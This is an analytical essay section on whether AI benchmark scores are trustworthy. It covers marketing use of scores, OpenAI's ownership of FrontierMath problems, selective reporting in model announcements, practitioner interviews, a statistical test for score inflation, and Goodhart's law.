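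Some of the exaggeration comes from the benchmark makers. MMMU and MMLU-Pro were meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a proposed level at which AI matches at least the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The proposal doesn't specify which tasks or which adults count, so a score on either benchmark can't show how close a model is to that level. Humanity's Last Exam was originally going to be called "Humanity's Last Stand". But its organisers also warned that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research on its own. A company that quotes only the score omits this warning.

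### The argument that benchmarks are marketing

Complaints about the commercial use of benchmarks predate the Oxford review. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported experts' concern about companies advertising scores in fields such as health care and law. Gizmodo's article on the Oxford review, *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*, makes a mild version of the complaint, that companies can turn well-intended tests into marketing. On that view, a test may be sound and only the advertising at fault.

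The stronger view, that better methods would miss the point, needs a longer argument:

- High scores bring companies customers, investment and prestige.
- The companies that benefit increasingly write the tests, pay for them or choose which results the public sees.
- A company can raise a score without equally improving the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Any replacement benchmark that becomes important will face the same pressures.
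- Therefore better methods cannot make benchmarks into trustworthy measurements.

Each of the first four claims is at least partly true, but together they don't establish the conclusion, which also requires the pressures to be stronger than any check outsiders could apply. Financial markets put similar pressure on company accounts, and investors respond by demanding audits. Audits sometimes fail, but audited accounts are still more informative than unaudited ones.

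Branford and Kraft develop the argument further without assuming bad faith, and they accept that most researchers want good tests. They argue that laboratories have to compete on leading benchmarks because these bring rewards, and that only rich laboratories can afford to compete at the top. For example, most popular language-model benchmarks test only English. Data in other languages costs money to collect and wouldn't raise those scores, so developers have less reason to collect it. Their models then serve speakers of those languages less well, and researchers who work on the problem get less recognition.

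Branford and Kraft, following the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Maeve McKeown, call this an "avoidable structural injustice", a harm that arises largely from ordinary, well-intentioned behaviour but that powerful organisations could prevent. They welcome better statistics and clearer definitions, but argue that these would leave the same organisations in charge of deciding what counts as progress. They want evaluations that fit particular uses and places, and that the people affected can help design and contest.

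This is a good argument for changing who designs benchmarks, but it doesn't show that existing scores are wrong. A test of English can measure English accurately and still distort the field's priorities. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and make outsiders feel unable to contribute. Interviews with practitioners show that engineers also use benchmarks to find out whether their changes work.

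### Who owned FrontierMath

The maths benchmark FrontierMath shows how a company can gain influence over a test that appears independent. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before announcing its o3 model that December and reporting an impressive FrontierMath score. Even then, Epoch didn't explain what OpenAI owned or could see.

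Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch acknowledged that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about these terms. The contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

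Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train o3 on the problems. They consider this arrangement incompatible with trustworthy evaluation. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, access to the problems could have given it two advantages that its rivals lacked. It could have selected whichever version of a model scored best on them, or studied them to decide what kinds of maths its models should practise.

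The held-out set provides a partial check. If a model had learned the 250 solutions that OpenAI could see, it should do worse on the other 50. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model that solves about 25% of both groups, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50)

or about 6.7 percentage points. The gap would have to exceed 13 points to be statistically significant. The check would therefore catch wholesale memorisation but could easily miss a five-point advantage. It also can't detect an advantage that extends to both groups, such as practice on similar problems. OpenAI was to receive the statements of the 50 problems too, and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

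None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. On the later and harder Tier 4, its models also solved problems that Epoch had withheld from it. The main damage was to trust, because readers of the o3 announcement in December 2024 could not have known to ask for a comparison of results on the problems OpenAI could access and those it could not. Epoch has promised that in future it will tell contributors and the public about sponsors and data access from the start. This is an easy and useful repair, although OpenAI went on to commission more problems.

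### Which results companies advertise

A company can also mislead customers with benchmarks it doesn't control, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose two equally good chatbots take 20 benchmarks and each wins ten. If each company publishes only the ten its chatbot won, each appears to have the better product. Larger tests and better answer keys wouldn't prevent this, because the published scores are already accurate.

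Baack and colleagues collected announcements for 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025 and found that the announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two new models by their announcements would often have found few benchmarks in common.

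Companies also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A model that had improved only at programming could therefore appear to have improved more broadly.

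Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Of the people who wrote the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark that it had at least partly created, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. A company may have good reasons to write a test, especially for a new kind of product, but it then controls the questions, the scoring and the decision to publish.

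Known faults seem to have done little to discourage companies from mentioning a benchmark. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported that many of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong. The report didn't stop companies from mentioning the exam, but the exam was new that year and its use was still growing, so the timing doesn't show that they ignored the report.

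Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight in announcements now function more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standardised measurements. Their evidence supports this conclusion about how companies label results, but is weaker on whether companies hide bad ones. The models in the study produced text, images, audio or video, and an announcement of an image generator won't include a speech benchmark. The researchers also couldn't see the results that companies left out. None of the highlighted benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, but companies usually report those results in separate technical documents, which the study excluded. The study covered only 2025, so it can't directly show whether announcements have become more selective.

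Outsiders could test for selective reporting by running each company's models on the benchmarks its announcement left out. If the models usually did worse on those, customers would know roughly how much to discount the published scores. Publishing a standard set of results for every model would solve much of the problem, but a company with a weak result has little reason to agree.

### What practitioners do with scores

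Benchmarks have uses besides advertising. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, often where no customer would see the result.

One developer described finding that a score had fallen, tracing the drop to a mistake and working late to find a better version before release. Another called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A model that scored badly might be dropped, but one that scored well still needed other tests. It makes sense to treat bad scores as more informative, because developers have many ways to raise a score artificially and little reason to lower one.

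Among the people interviewed, researchers relied on benchmarks most. One said that a paper whose method didn't beat the existing scores would not get published. Many of those who worked on products or policy found benchmarks inadequate for deciding whether a model was good enough to use. A software developer had never seen anyone base a critical decision on a benchmark. A medical AI researcher found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models worked in the clinic. Several interviewees had built their own tests, and one company checked its models by hand because the differences that mattered to it were too subtle for tests to detect.

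The most satisfied benchmark users included people who worked on speech recognition, the subject of DARPA's first contest. The usual score is the rate at which a program gets words wrong, which is close to what the program's users care about. After almost forty years of competition, people in the field still found this score useful. This counts against the idea that commercial and professional rewards must eventually ruin a benchmark, and suggests that a close match between test and use offers some protection.

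Nineteen interviews can show that these private uses exist, but not how common they are. The team recruited participants through its own professional networks, recommendations and social media, and at least 16 of the 19 were men. People who agree to talk about benchmarks for an hour probably take them more seriously than most. The interviews date from September 2024, before some of the most heavily advertised benchmarks existed. Engineers may also use different benchmarks in private from the ones their companies advertise, so the private ones can be useful even if the advertised ones are misleading.

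### Testing advertised benchmarks for inflation

If companies train mainly for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look better on those than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this prediction. Their main purpose was to put models and benchmarks on a single scale, even when the models had taken different tests. They assumed that

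score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team estimated all these quantities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o had a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

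To look for inflation, the researchers divided benchmarks into two groups. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups and held its difficulty constant, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

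Estimated capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so this is roughly two and a half months of progress. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the team repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. On average, 22% of the random splits produced a difference at least as large, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on the shared benchmark. By the usual 5% standard, this is not statistically significant evidence of inflation.

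The result makes it unlikely that large, uneven inflation accounts for much of the recent progress in benchmark scores. It leaves several other possibilities open:

- A modest effect may exist. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss one, and the difference it found was in the direction that critics predict.
- A few companies may inflate their scores a lot while most do not. An average over many models would hide this, including cases such as Llama 4, where Meta advertised a version that it did not release.
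- Developers may train for both groups. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if one developer had reported it once, and the others may still have resembled tasks that companies practise heavily.
- All the models may have gained equally. If training made every model look 0.3 units more capable on a benchmark, the formula would usually treat that benchmark as 0.3 units easier and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged.

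The last possibility is the most serious, because collecting more scores of the same kind wouldn't resolve it. The method compares models with one another, so it can detect inflation that differs between models but can hardly detect inflation they all share. This makes it suitable for ranking models but not for establishing what they can do. New tests that don't resemble existing benchmarks, or trials with real users, would be more informative.

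A small average effect can still matter among the best models, because the top ten in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another. An advantage of 0.12 units for one of them could change the order. A company can also find benchmarks that make its model look good, without inflating any score, because models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

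Google DeepMind paid for the study, and two of its five authors work there. The other three work at Epoch AI, which OpenAI had paid to create FrontierMath. But Epoch has published the code, so critics can check the analysis and have more reason to trust it than if a company had announced the same conclusion without showing its data.

### From a commercial motive to a bad measurement

A company's funding doesn't make a test worthless, though people often conclude that it does. A butcher's scales also exist to make money, and the butcher would gain if they read a little high, but customers can rely on them if an inspector checks them against known weights. The butcher's motive doesn't change what the scales read, but it is a reason to inspect them.

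Messick argued that validity concerns the evidence for an interpretation of a score, and a benchmark maker's motive is not direct evidence of that kind. DARPA ran its speech recognition contest to account for its budget, yet the contest correctly identified the better approach. Conversely, many of the weak benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came from academics with nothing to sell.

A company's motive matters when outsiders can't check its results, as with a private test. Customers should then give the score less weight, because the company would probably have published a good result and withheld a bad one. The argument that benchmarks are marketing is therefore strongest for private benchmarks and selected comparisons, and much weaker for a public test that independent researchers can run and inspect.

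### When a target stops being a good measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about British monetary policy. Critics of benchmarks often treat it as proof that every important benchmark must decay. It describes a tendency, however, and a simple model shows what the tendency depends on:

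score = ability + test-specific gain

The test-specific gain is the part of a model's score that comes from something other than the ability being tested, such as memorised answers or practice with the format. If every model has the same gain, all the scores are too high but the ranking is correct. If the gains differ, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a model with an ability of 60 and a gain of 5 scores 65, while a weaker model with an ability of 58 and a gain of 12 scores 70.

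How much this matters depends on how widely the models' abilities vary. If ability and gain are unrelated, the correlation between score and ability is

SD of ability/√(SD of ability² + SD of gain²)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Among models of all kinds, abilities might have a standard deviation of 10 points and gains one of 3. The correlation is then 0.96, so the scores are an excellent guide. Among the five leading models, abilities might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. With the same spread of gains, the correlation falls to 0.55. The same benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones while being a poor guide to which of the leaders is best. Unfortunately, the order of the leaders is what companies most want to advertise.

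How quickly a benchmark decays also depends on the easiest way for developers to raise their scores. In a speech recognition contest with new recordings, the most reliable way is to recognise speech better, although a team can still tune its program to the accents in the contest. On a public multiple-choice test, a developer can improve its score quickly by training on similar questions. Benchmark makers can close off such shortcuts or test complete tasks instead of convenient substitutes. Developers still have an incentive to raise their scores, but more of the work they do to raise them is then useful.

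ImageNet's stable ranking shows that benchmarks don't inevitably decay, although chatbot benchmarks face greater pressure because far more money depends on their results. But without rewards, benchmarks would lose much of their value to researchers. Several practitioners interviewed by Hardy and colleagues thought benchmarks had driven progress in AI, partly because a public dataset attracts people to a problem. Competition on a benchmark can both improve models and make the benchmark less accurate, and the balance differs between tests.

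### A guide for developers and a certificate for the public

Koyejo, who co-wrote the interview study, thinks much of the dispute comes from using one number both to guide development and to certify the result. He connects these two uses with the distinction that the philosopher Michael Scriven drew in 1967 between formative and summative evaluation. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are still developing it, and summative evaluation judges whether the finished thing works. A teacher who marks a draft so that a student can revise it is doing formative evaluation, while an examiner who decides whether a student may practise medicine is doing summative evaluation.

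Checking whether a change improved a system requires different evidence from estimating the system's error rate. A developer who wants to know whether a change helped needs only the difference between two scores, so it doesn't matter if both are ten points too high. A hospital that wants an error rate below 1% needs an accurate estimate of the rate itself, under the conditions in which its staff will use the system.

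Who is harmed by a misleading score also depends on who relies on it. A developer may waste a round of training but can usually recover. If a hospital relies on the score, the harm falls on patients, who had no say in the choice of test. Advertising makes this kind of mistake more likely because it presents a score to the public as evidence that a product is ready, when developers had used that score to choose between models.

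Companies that buy AI systems can protect themselves by running a trial before they commit, but regulators often can't. They may have to set a public standard in advance or respond after the harm with recalls and penalties. Branford and Kraft point out that the European Union's AI Act already sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Once a law includes a pass mark, every developer has a reason to reach it with as little effort as possible. Goodhart's law is therefore most dangerous in regulation, where the public most needs accurate scores.

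Regulators certify medical devices and aircraft, which have defined uses and which inspectors can test under known conditions. A chatbot may help one person with homework and another with chest pain, and nobody yet knows how to certify a system for such open-ended use.
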